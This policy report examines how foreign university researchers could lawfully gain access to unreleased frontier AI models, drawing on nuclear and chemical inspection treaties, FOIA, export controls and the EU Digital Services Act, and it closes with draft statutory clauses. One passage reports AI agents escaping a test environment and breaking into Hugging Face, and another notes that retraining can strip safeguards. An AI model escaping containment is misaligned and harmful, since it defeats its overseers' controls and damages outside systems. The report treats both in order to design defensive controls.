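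The United States and Britain agreed to a memorandum on AI safety on April 1, 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, consider exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They would share information in accordance with national laws and contracts. This gives developers a good deal of control, because the memorandum would not override a developer's agreement with the American institute that forbade passing on what testers saw.

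In late 2024, the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The developers had agreed to this. The memorandum gave neither institute a right to access the models or to bring in a university.

A broader technology memorandum, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, followed in September 2025. It provides for CAISI and the British institute to exchange staff and work on measurement, but it creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The United States suspended the deal within three months. British officials said this followed American demands for trade concessions in other areas, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement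 with UK over trade concerns* (2025). A research program that depended on this memorandum could have stopped because of an unrelated trade dispute.

Ten institutes, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, now cooperate in a network founded in 2024, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AISI. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI has promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026), so some members see the network as a place for negotiation as well as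 science.

The network's joint tests have not needed privileged access. Its first trial, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Another exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models with public weights follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants but not the United States.

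In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data, such as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. These practices help institutes understand each other's results but do not give them access to a model.

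The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding treaty among these instruments. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, including the United States and Britain, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state.

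The convention would not give anyone access to a model, even once in force. It requires states to manage AI risks and set up oversight, but lets them choose how, and it contains no inspection clause. Article 3 exempts most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, an exemption that would normally cover the model in the test case. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The EU has declared that it will meet its obligations concerning private companies mainly through the AI Act, so ratification does not add to the Commission's powers over developers.

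### How nuclear inspectors get in

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state signs a safeguards agreement that follows a standard text from the early 1970s.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it. Inspectors can read especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises instead of taking copies away.
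2. The agency proposes inspectors. The state may reject individuals, but if it keeps doing so the agency's board can take up the matter.
3. On routine visits, the inspectors go to agreed "strategic points", compare records with their own measurements, and install seals and cameras.
4. If they still cannot account for the material, the agency may ask for a special inspection elsewhere. The board can call on the state to grant urgent access without waiting for the end of a dispute.

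These agreements worked poorly against hidden sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while accepting routine inspections. The agency's members responded in 1997 with an optional Additional Protocol. States that join also declare related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can then visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take swabs, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

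The host may ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. It can restrict what inspectors see, as long as they can still credibly conclude that nothing undeclared is there. This standard would suit AI better than a fixed list of secrets. A developer could hide its customer records and its plans for the next model, but would have to show inspectors enough of the current model to answer their question.

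The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. Its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did in 1993 after North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate, but the inspectors did not get into the sites. A similar AI agency could embarrass a government that shielded a developer, and perhaps prompt sanctions, but it would not get access to a model within a three-month project.

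### How chemical inspections protect companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer comparison because many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary commercial uses. Every member must set up a national authority and pass laws that bind its companies. Companies report to the authority, which deals with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A factory that makes certain precursor chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours.

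Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block the demand by a three-quarters vote if it finds it frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Otherwise the host must admit the team, though it can negotiate and prepare for up to 108 hours after the team enters the country before letting inspectors past the perimeter. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

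During the visit the host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. If the host keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with chemical weapons. An AI agreement could not simply copy this list, because evaluators need computers to examine a model, while inspectors can examine a chemical plant without them.

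The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to request as little information as it needs. The organisation classifies sensitive material and gives it only to staff who need it. These staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If someone leaks information, the director-general investigates and can discipline the person responsible or, in a serious case, also waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission handles disputes between a member state and the organisation over leaks.

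These terms persuaded chemical companies to accept inspections, but they would need changes for AI. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a developer whose leaked weights were worth billions of dollars could not recover the money from the organisation. The OPCW also needs a state's consent to release information about that state, apart from general information about how the convention is working. If the same rule applied to the university team, the developer's government could veto the team's paper.

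Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that refuses an inspection breaks its own country's law. If the country refuses, the other members can suspend its rights, as they did with Syria's vote in 2021, and take serious cases to the United Nations. But a powerful member can weaken the rules when it writes them into domestic law. The 1998 US act that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. The United States also refuses to let samples leave the country for analysis. It would probably want similar exceptions in an agreement on access to frontier models.

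No challenge inspection took place in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one makes a public accusation and risks finding nothing. A clearinghouse should therefore rely on routine applications, which do not require anyone to accuse a developer.

### Proposals for an AI agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance, and spread access to AI and its benefits. Belfield argues that governments will want proof that other countries are not undercutting their safety rules, while developers will want to avoid supplying slightly different information to a dozen regulators. Having the agency promote AI as well as police it would encourage countries without developers to join.

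Belfield's agency would grow out of existing institutions in five phases. National institutes would first test new models and then build up their network. International summits would turn common practice into agreed safeguards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the policy it promised, and move on to remote cryptographic checks. Finally, auditors would visit data centers to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

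Most of these audits would examine hardware rather than model behavior. Belfield expects national institutes to get "structured access to the model, and perhaps the weights themselves", though he also suggests states could eventually let the agency's auditors run tests in their data centers. Governments have started on the first two phases, but without the compulsory national regimes that he thought would support the later ones.

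To encourage countries to take part, he would let them import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. This would put pressure on countries that buy chips, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and train many of the models that foreign researchers want to study.

A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Belfield compares it with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits national regulators rather than every airline. Countries would probably find this less intrusive, but a certificate would show only that a regulator meets the standard. It would help the British team only if the standard required regulators to admit foreign researchers.

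The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a far stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The institute fears that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, so its treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the main American threshold, and move advanced chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would make sure that nobody exceeded the cap. The treaty would prevent the creation of most new models a clearinghouse might study, rather than provide access to them.

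There is a good general argument for handling evaluations internationally. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assessed nine policy areas by asking whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to avoid rules, whether some countries lack expertise, and whether shared standards would help. It found strong benefits from internationalisation in five areas, including model evaluations. But sharing evaluation results would provide much of that benefit without giving foreign academics access to the models.

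### Would a treaty work for software?

Inspectors can take inventory of nuclear material and find that a kilogram of plutonium is missing. But an inventory would not reveal the theft of a model, because someone who copies it leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up only two terabytes, so the copy would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Belfield replies that training, unlike the finished model, is easy to see. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. This addresses the worry about secret training if progress keeps depending on enormous amounts of computing, which he states as an assumption, but it doesn't address the worry about theft. A research agreement could better address theft by keeping the weights on the developer's machines and having the foreign team work through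 a secure connection or travel to the site. People, commands and results would then have to cross the border, but the model would not.

The treaty's wording could also become outdated quickly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that came down before completing an orbit, and did not agree to a ban on such weapons until 1979. A treaty that covered only models above a fixed compute threshold would have a similar loophole, and states usually amend treaties more slowly than legislatures amend laws. The main text could state the purpose of access and leave the threshold to a technical annex that members can update by vote.

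### Why would a state share a security asset?

Governments increasingly see frontier models as something to guard. During the June 2026 controls, an American official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Mythos had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

Allies had no special protection from the US controls. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the Commerce Department partly relaxed the controls on June 26, only American organisations regained access. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at the AI safety institutes' July meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant US government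 information before any similar restrictions.

Chatham House argues that excluding foreign institutes leaves everyone with weaker evidence and does not make the United States readier for a crisis that crosses borders, such as a financial crash caused by AI. That is a good reason to share access with a few trusted institutes, but a less persuasive one for including a university that wants to retrain the model, since officials could get most of the evidence from the institutes.

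The nuclear precedent offers some hope. Because the United States has nuclear weapons, it did not have to accept safeguards, but it volunteered its civilian plants for inspection and excluded activities with direct national security significance. It could likewise allow inspection of models meant for general sale and withhold those it uses in intelligence work, but these may be the same models. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

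### What can countries without developers offer?

Few countries have a leading developer, so most would ask for access and offer none in return. But they have other things to trade. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Norway and the United Arab Emirates host data centers for American companies. Britain has an institute whose testers have found weaknesses that developers wanted to fix.

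The small number of hosts also makes an agreement easier to negotiate. A deal between the United States and a few allies would cover many of the models researchers want. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, though Chatham House warns that it would deepen the fears of countries left outside. An agreement with China would be much harder to reach. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so foreign researchers can already study many of these models without an agreement, though only after release.

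Governments could also recognise each other's evaluations. The EU and the United States have done this for drug factories since 2019, generally relying on each other's inspections instead of sending their own staff. If the British institute had tested a model thoroughly, other countries could accept its report, and the developer would not have to repeat the tests for each of them. Belfield expects companies to favour such harmonisation for this reason. The countries would need comparable methods, which the network's guidance supports. They would also need enough detail to judge each other's work, and a classified American benchmark would not provide it.

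Recognising test results would not help the university team, because others would have run the tests to answer their own questions. Governments would help more by recognising each other's vetting. If the American government accepted a British check of the team's identities, funding and computer security, the researchers would not have to be vetted again in California, and neither government would have to give up control of a model.

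### A British team and a Californian model

If the developer agrees to the project, the first legal question is whether the model is under export control. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. The department can still control a named model by letter, as it did in June. If it controlled this model, the team would need a licence whether it worked from Britain or flew to California.

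Routing the work through the clearinghouse's own computers would not avoid the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace every tool that passes requests to a controlled model, because foreign users of the tool count too.

Even if the model is not controlled, some of its answers may be. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that testing a model's knowledge of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could release controlled information to the person running the test. The team wants to study how retraining changes a model's behaviour, but retraining can remove safeguards, and the altered model might then include controlled information in its answer to an innocent question. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by keeping weapons topics out of the experiments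 and logging prompts and replies.

The rules also depend on nationality. Licence exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, which may be enough for the team's British members. They do not cover a Chinese doctoral student, and giving her controlled technology in Britain would count as a re-export to China. She would need her own licence, based partly on her CV, and could not take part in the controlled work while she waited. For military information, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Losing a member for half of a three-month project could ruin it, so the team should settle this before the three months begin.

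The researchers then have to take home what they have learned, and even a conversation can count as an export. Lawfare, a national security law website, warns that even informally discussing with foreigners how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need government authorisation. The rules for dual-use technology exclude published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Most findings about deception would qualify if the team were free to publish them.

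That condition conflicts with the promises a developer is likely to demand. The researchers can keep the exclusion if they accept a review that only removes the developer's own secrets. If they also let the developer or the clearinghouse block details that might help an attacker, they may lose the exclusion for those results. They could then need a licence to send any controlled technology in their unpublished notes to Britain. Recordings of the model's internal states raise the same problem, and could also reveal how the model works. The safest arrangement would be to leave the recordings on a server in the United States and clear the findings for export before the team went home.

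An agreement between the two governments could settle much of this in one article:

> Each government shall accept the other's vetting of researchers for approved projects. It shall exempt those projects from export licences for access and for results that do not concern weapons. It shall ensure that the other country's researchers have access to models on the same terms as its own.

The Commerce Department could probably implement the exemption by changing its own rules, as long as the results were not subject to the separate controls on military information. Accepting British vetting would require little more than an administrative decision. The last sentence would achieve the least, although it sounds the most generous, because American researchers have no right of access either. If the developer refused the British team, equal treatment would give it no remedy, since a team from Stanford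 would have none.

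## How can secrets be kept while outside researchers are let in?

American law already protects information that developers give the government, but mostly by forbidding officials to share it, which would also keep it from outside researchers. A clearinghouse needs a statute that lets it share secrets with approved researchers and sets penalties for anyone who misuses them. US statistical agencies have worked under a similar law for more than twenty years. The EU opened a similar route to social media data in October 2025, but reportedly no requests had been approved by mid-September 2026.

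### What officials may not pass on

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose a company's confidential information to any extent "not authorized by law". It covers trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work", according to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021). It applies whether the company supplied the information or officials learned it during an examination. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from the job. If a CAISI official let the university team read a model's internal states without legal authority, the official, rather than the team, would be committing the crime.

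A statute can supply that authority. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can too, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make it. The Court also held that a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to stop a planned disclosure, so a developer could go to court as soon as it learned that academics were about to see its model. Such a lawsuit is a bigger obstacle than prosecution, which is rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions under the Trade Secrets Act in fiscal year 2026.

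The Act does much less to deter the academics. To convict under it, prosecutors must show that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. A visiting researcher who leaked a secret would more likely face a lawsuit from the developer. Prosecutors could also use the separate law on stealing trade secrets, but they would have to prove that the researcher meant to benefit someone other than the owner.

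Agencies can already get around this by taking the researchers on loan. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, during which they count as federal employees under the Trade Secrets Act. The team could join CAISI this way and see whatever CAISI sees, unless the developer's agreement ruled this out. But CAISI would set the team's assignment and have a say over what the team published.

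### What the public can request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a developer's competitors, request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person.

Many courts used to protect confidential business information only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps. The trial judge found that releasing the figures could cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed because "confidential" ordinarily means private or secret and requires no proof of harm. It held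 that information counts as confidential at least when the owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

The Court did not decide whether that promise is essential. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* to the exemption tells agencies that it usually isn't. If a company keeps the information private and the agency said nothing about disclosure, the information is still confidential. It loses protection if the agency indicated at the time that it would publish the information, unless other factors outweigh that indication.

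Model weights would easily pass this test, since developers guard them closely and no clearinghouse would accept them without promising secrecy. They might also count as a trade secret, a term FOIA defines more narrowly than ordinary commercial law. The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* describes a trade secret as the product of "either innovation or substantial effort" and requires that it be directly linked to the production process.

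The exemption protects the team's own work less reliably, because it covers only information "obtained from a person" and courts do not count a federal agency as a person. If researchers working as CAISI staff discovered a sequence of prompts that made a model help with a cyberattack, that information would come from the government. The developer could argue that the prompts reveal how its model works, but a judge might disagree.

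Agencies once used Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold material that might help someone break the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on stored explosives. An agency can still classify a dangerous finding, but that would keep it from most of the researchers who could check it. The agency can also withhold a finding under the law enforcement exemption where that applies, but a study of how models behave is not law enforcement.

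Congress can fill the gap through Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute specifically protects. The statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding or say which types of information it may withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, so a clearinghouse bill with only a general promise of secrecy would not create the exemption. The law on cooperative research agreements separately protects results, but only for work under such an agreement and for at most five years.

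### If the clearinghouse is a private nonprofit

The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal personnel and FOIA to federal agencies, so neither would apply directly to a private nonprofit. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study by university researchers. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the government had never obtained them, even though it had paid for the study and could have done so.

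Congress narrowed this protection in 1998, during the dispute over data from the Harvard air pollution study, which the Health Effects Institute was still reanalysing. A spending act that year made some data from federally funded research available through FOIA if the government relied on the published findings in an action with the force of law. The implementing rules exclude trade secrets and commercial information, so a developer's weights would stay protected. But if the Commerce Department cited the university team's paper in a regulation, a rival company might be able to request the team's measurements.

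The nonprofit would protect secrets mainly through contracts. The developer could sue over a leak, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would let it do so in federal court. But the developer could collect only what a defendant has, and three academics could not pay for a stolen frontier model. A contract also cannot stop a court from ordering the nonprofit to hand over its files in someone else's lawsuit, although a judge can limit who sees them. If the team worked at a public university, state public-records law might apply to any material it took back to campus.

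Government money or control could also bring the nonprofit under FOIA, which treats government-controlled corporations as agencies. A clearinghouse whose board the president appointed, for example, might have to answer records requests. If CAISI obtained the model first and passed it to the nonprofit, CAISI's officials would still need legal authority for the transfer. A private clearinghouse avoids public-records requests more easily than a public one, but it still needs a statute to receive secrets from the government or to make leaks a crime.

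### The Digital Services Act, step by step

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to non-public data. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, or the measures companies take against them. The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025).

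1. **Application.** The lead researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the country where the platform is based or to the one in the researcher's own country. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can request data that no catalogue lists.
2. **Vetting.** The regulator in the platform's country checks each applicant's affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, funding and security plans. It also checks whether the project needs the data. It has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
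3. **Reasoned request.** If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request that sets the start and end of access and the conditions. It publishes a summary of the project and the conditions on the portal.
4. **The company's response.** The platform has 15 days to seek changes. It may argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.
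5. **Access.** The researchers receive the data or work in a secure environment. The platform must supply the documentation they need to understand the data. It may not add rules on deletion or on standard analytical tools that hinder the research, unless the regulator's request includes them.
6. **Publication.** Each researcher promises in advance to make the results available free of charge. The regulation gives the company no right to review the paper, though the regulator may take nondisclosure agreements into account when it sets the conditions.

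Commercial considerations can change how the platform provides the data, for example by adding security requirements, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. This is the regulation's most useful idea for a model clearinghouse, because a developer can call almost any request for access to an unreleased model a threat to its trade secrets.

The procedure is slow even if everyone meets the deadlines. The first decision can take 16 weeks, and the company's request for changes can add just over four. Mediation can add another 65 working days, or 13 weeks. The university team could wait about 33 weeks to start a three-month project, and by then the developer might have started selling the model or replaced it.

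### How the EU's system has worked

Researchers have filed far fewer applications for data access than expected. In a survey by Ireland's media regulator, 103 of 116 researchers planned to apply within the first year, and together they expected to file 602 applications, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On and What's Next* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 by May 19, 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, which is 8% of the forecast for the full year.

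A Commission official said in Brandstätter's (2026) *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that none of the requests had yet led to access. That seems to have still been true in September. Bruns's (2026) notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, record that regulators had still approved no applications under Article 40(4). Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only making a request, so their claim was probably premature.

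*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a refused team's account of what went wrong with its application. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission was also investigating. Two of them had taken part in a pilot for the new system. On February 19, 2026, Ireland's regulator told them they had failed five of the seven criteria.

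The applicants failed to prove even that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator that had to decide. They also said too little about their independence and security, the data and period they needed, and how they would protect personal data when they published. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the decision, but that regulator gave only an opinion, and Irish law applied.

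Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is fair advice, but the procedure could probably have been clearer if such well-prepared applicants misread it. They had also applied before much of the official guidance came out. Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered.

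Nobody yet knows how companies will respond to formal requests. A platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data might have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that it has already fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. In that decision, the Commission treated charging researchers for access as an unlawful restriction, at least where the platform offered no separate route for them, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

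Researchers apply to the platforms themselves for public data, so this part of the Act shows what happens when companies do the vetting. Bruns notes in another post that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to figures researchers reported to a tracker in Berlin. The figures cover only researchers who chose to report, and the applications may have differed in quality. But so wide a gap suggests that the choice of company mattered a lot, which is a good reason to have a regulator do the vetting, even a slow one.

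The system will soon cover OpenAI, a frontier developer. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Researchers could then ask for internal data on how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources, or for the results of tests OpenAI ran before launching a feature.

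The university team would get much less from this. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to the rest of the chatbot. A right to receive data does not include a right to retrain a model on the company's computers, even if a bold applicant could argue that the weights are "data" because they are a file of numbers. An unreleased model is also not yet part of the designated service.

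### US statistical data

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002, which Congress re-enacted in 2018, protects information that people and companies give the government for statistics under a promise of secrecy. Agencies may use it only for statistical purposes unless whoever supplied it consents. The Act forbids releasing the information under FOIA, so competitors cannot get a company's answers that way.

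The Act lets an agency bring in outsiders by making them its "agents". A university researcher signs an agreement to obey the agency's confidentiality laws and works temporarily under the supervision of its staff. The researcher then faces the same penalty for a wilful leak as an official does, up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The company that supplied the data has no say in who studies it.

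Many researchers work in secure rooms that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners at more than 30 sites. They take an oath that binds them for life. They cannot take the data home, and staff check each table or result before it leaves to make sure nobody could identify a person or company from it. Sixteen statistical agencies and offices now accept requests through a common application. The 2018 law requires set timeframes for decisions and a way to appeal a refusal.

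The main limitation for AI research is that a statistical purpose is defined as describing groups without identifying their members. A paper on how one developer's model behaves after retraining necessarily identifies the developer. The team could perhaps publish averages across ten unnamed models, but with so few frontier developers, readers could probably guess which was which. Congress could copy the rules on agents and penalties, but it would have to drop the rule on anonymity.

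### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

This Senate bill would have created a system similar to the EU's in the United States. Senators introduced it in December 2022 and again in June 2023, and the second version expired with that Congress in January 2025. The National Science Foundation would have chosen the research projects, and social media companies would have had to supply the data. The Federal Trade Commission would have set privacy and security safeguards and taken action against companies that refused to comply.

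Separating scientific review from security review would suit a clearinghouse. Scientists can judge whether a study of deception in models is worth doing, but few of them know how to protect weights from a foreign intelligence service. The EU gives both reviews to one national regulator, which may be one reason they take months. Under separate reviews, however, a research team would need two approvals, so a statute should require both reviews to run at the same time.

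### Comparing the rules in force

| | Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | US statistical law |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets researchers | The regulator in the platform's country | The agency that holds the data |
| Who may refuse | The regulator; the company may seek changes or go to court | The agency |
| Where the data stay | Wherever the regulator decides, including a secure environment | Usually in a secure room or behind a secure connection |
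| Who reviews the paper | Nobody, unless the access conditions require it | Agency staff check results before they leave |
| Penalty for a leak | Loss of access; other penalties depend on data protection law, national law and contracts | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

The EU system is better than the American one at getting data out of a company, but worse at protecting the data once researchers have access. American statistical agencies usually hold the data already, so they don't have to argue with a company over each project. A model clearinghouse would face both problems, because the developer would still have the model and would worry about what researchers might do with it.

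### A model can be misused as well as disclosed

A secure room protects a dataset well because the main danger is that somebody copies it, but a model can cause harm even if nobody copies it. Suppose the university team's retraining removes the safeguards and one member asks the model to find a way into a hospital's network. The researcher could remember the answer and use it later. A law that punished only disclosure might not apply, because no file would have left the building.

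The model might also act on its own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped a test environment. A clearinghouse would therefore have to cut its test machines off from the internet and limit which tools the model could use. Rules written for data, such as census figures, rarely address this risk because they were written to guard only against people.

Limiting how much data the team can take out of the room would still help against theft. At one gigabyte a day, the team could export only 90 gigabytes in 90 days, or 4.5% of a two-terabyte model. But a gigabyte of text holds roughly 250 million tokens, so a dishonest researcher could still export enough of the model's replies to copy many of its abilities by distillation. Clearinghouse staff would have to check the content of exports as well as their size.

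Somebody must also log the research team's work to detect misuse, without showing the developer the test questions. The Digital Services Act regulation offers a workable model. If the regulator requires a secure environment, its operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records for audits and provide enough computing power for the project. The operator can be a third party, so a clearinghouse could keep the logs and show the developer the relevant part only if it suspected a breach.

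Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an auditing team see especially sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share. The first idea would work for the university team if one member needed to know a training recipe to interpret the results. The second is riskier in a study of deception, because the team would have to trust one model's summary of evidence about another.

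Reviewing the paper would be harder too. Statistical agencies have tested rules for this, such as refusing to release a figure that rests on too few companies. Nobody has an equivalent rule for deciding how much of a retraining method would help an attacker. Reviewers would have to use judgment, and cautious officials will tend to cut too much, because they may be blamed for a dangerous paper but not for a useless one. The law can counter this by setting a deadline and requiring a reason for each deletion.

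Goanta and Iamnitchi also point out that peer reviewers cannot check the results if contracts keep the data within the team. A clearinghouse could handle this better than a social media platform can, by keeping the altered model and the team's recordings for a year after publication and letting another approved team repeat the experiment. The deletion rule in Article 78 of the AI Act would make this difficult in Europe.

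The EU's practice of publishing a summary of each project also needs to change. These summaries help other researchers write better applications, but a summary of a project on an unreleased model could reveal to competitors what the developer is building. The clearinghouse could publish the summary when the model goes on sale, or after six months if it never does.

### The clauses the university team would need

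The following clauses would let the team enter and publish, assuming Congress has already created and funded the clearinghouse and set a penalty for developers that refuse access.

1. **Entry.** When the Clearinghouse approves a project, the developer shall give the research team the access stated in the approval, including the ability to modify an isolated copy of the model and read its internal states.
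2. **Objections.** Within 10 working days, the developer may object that it cannot provide the access or that the access would create a serious security risk. It shall propose an alternative that still allows the research. The Clearinghouse shall decide within 10 more working days.
3. **Onward sharing.** The Clearinghouse, and any agency that holds the model, may share the developer's information with the team for the approved project. This clause authorises that disclosure for the purposes of section 1905 of title 18.
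4. **Custody.** The model shall stay in a secure environment that the Clearinghouse has approved. The Clearinghouse shall keep the access logs, and the developer may see them only to investigate a suspected breach.
5. **Misuse.** Anyone who gains access under this Act and wilfully discloses protected information without permission, or wilfully uses the model for a purpose outside the approved project, faces up to five years in prison. This does not apply to reporting a suspected crime or danger to the authorities.
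6. **Public records.** Model weights, trade secrets and details that would materially help an attacker are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, whether the developer supplied them or the research produced them.
7. **Publication.** The team may publish 30 days after it submits its paper. Within that time, the Clearinghouse may remove only information that clause 6 protects, and shall explain each removal in writing. The developer may point out errors and secrets but may not block publication. The team may appeal a removal to a panel that includes independent scientists.

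The fifth clause applies to "anyone" so that it covers the private nonprofit's staff and the academics as well as federal employees. The sixth clause covers the team's own discoveries, which Exemption 4 might not protect. It also defines protected information narrowly, so that a developer could not use the clause to hide a finding that a model deceives its users. The FRONTIER Act's wider exception for "risk-prevention mechanisms" could let a developer hide part of such a finding.

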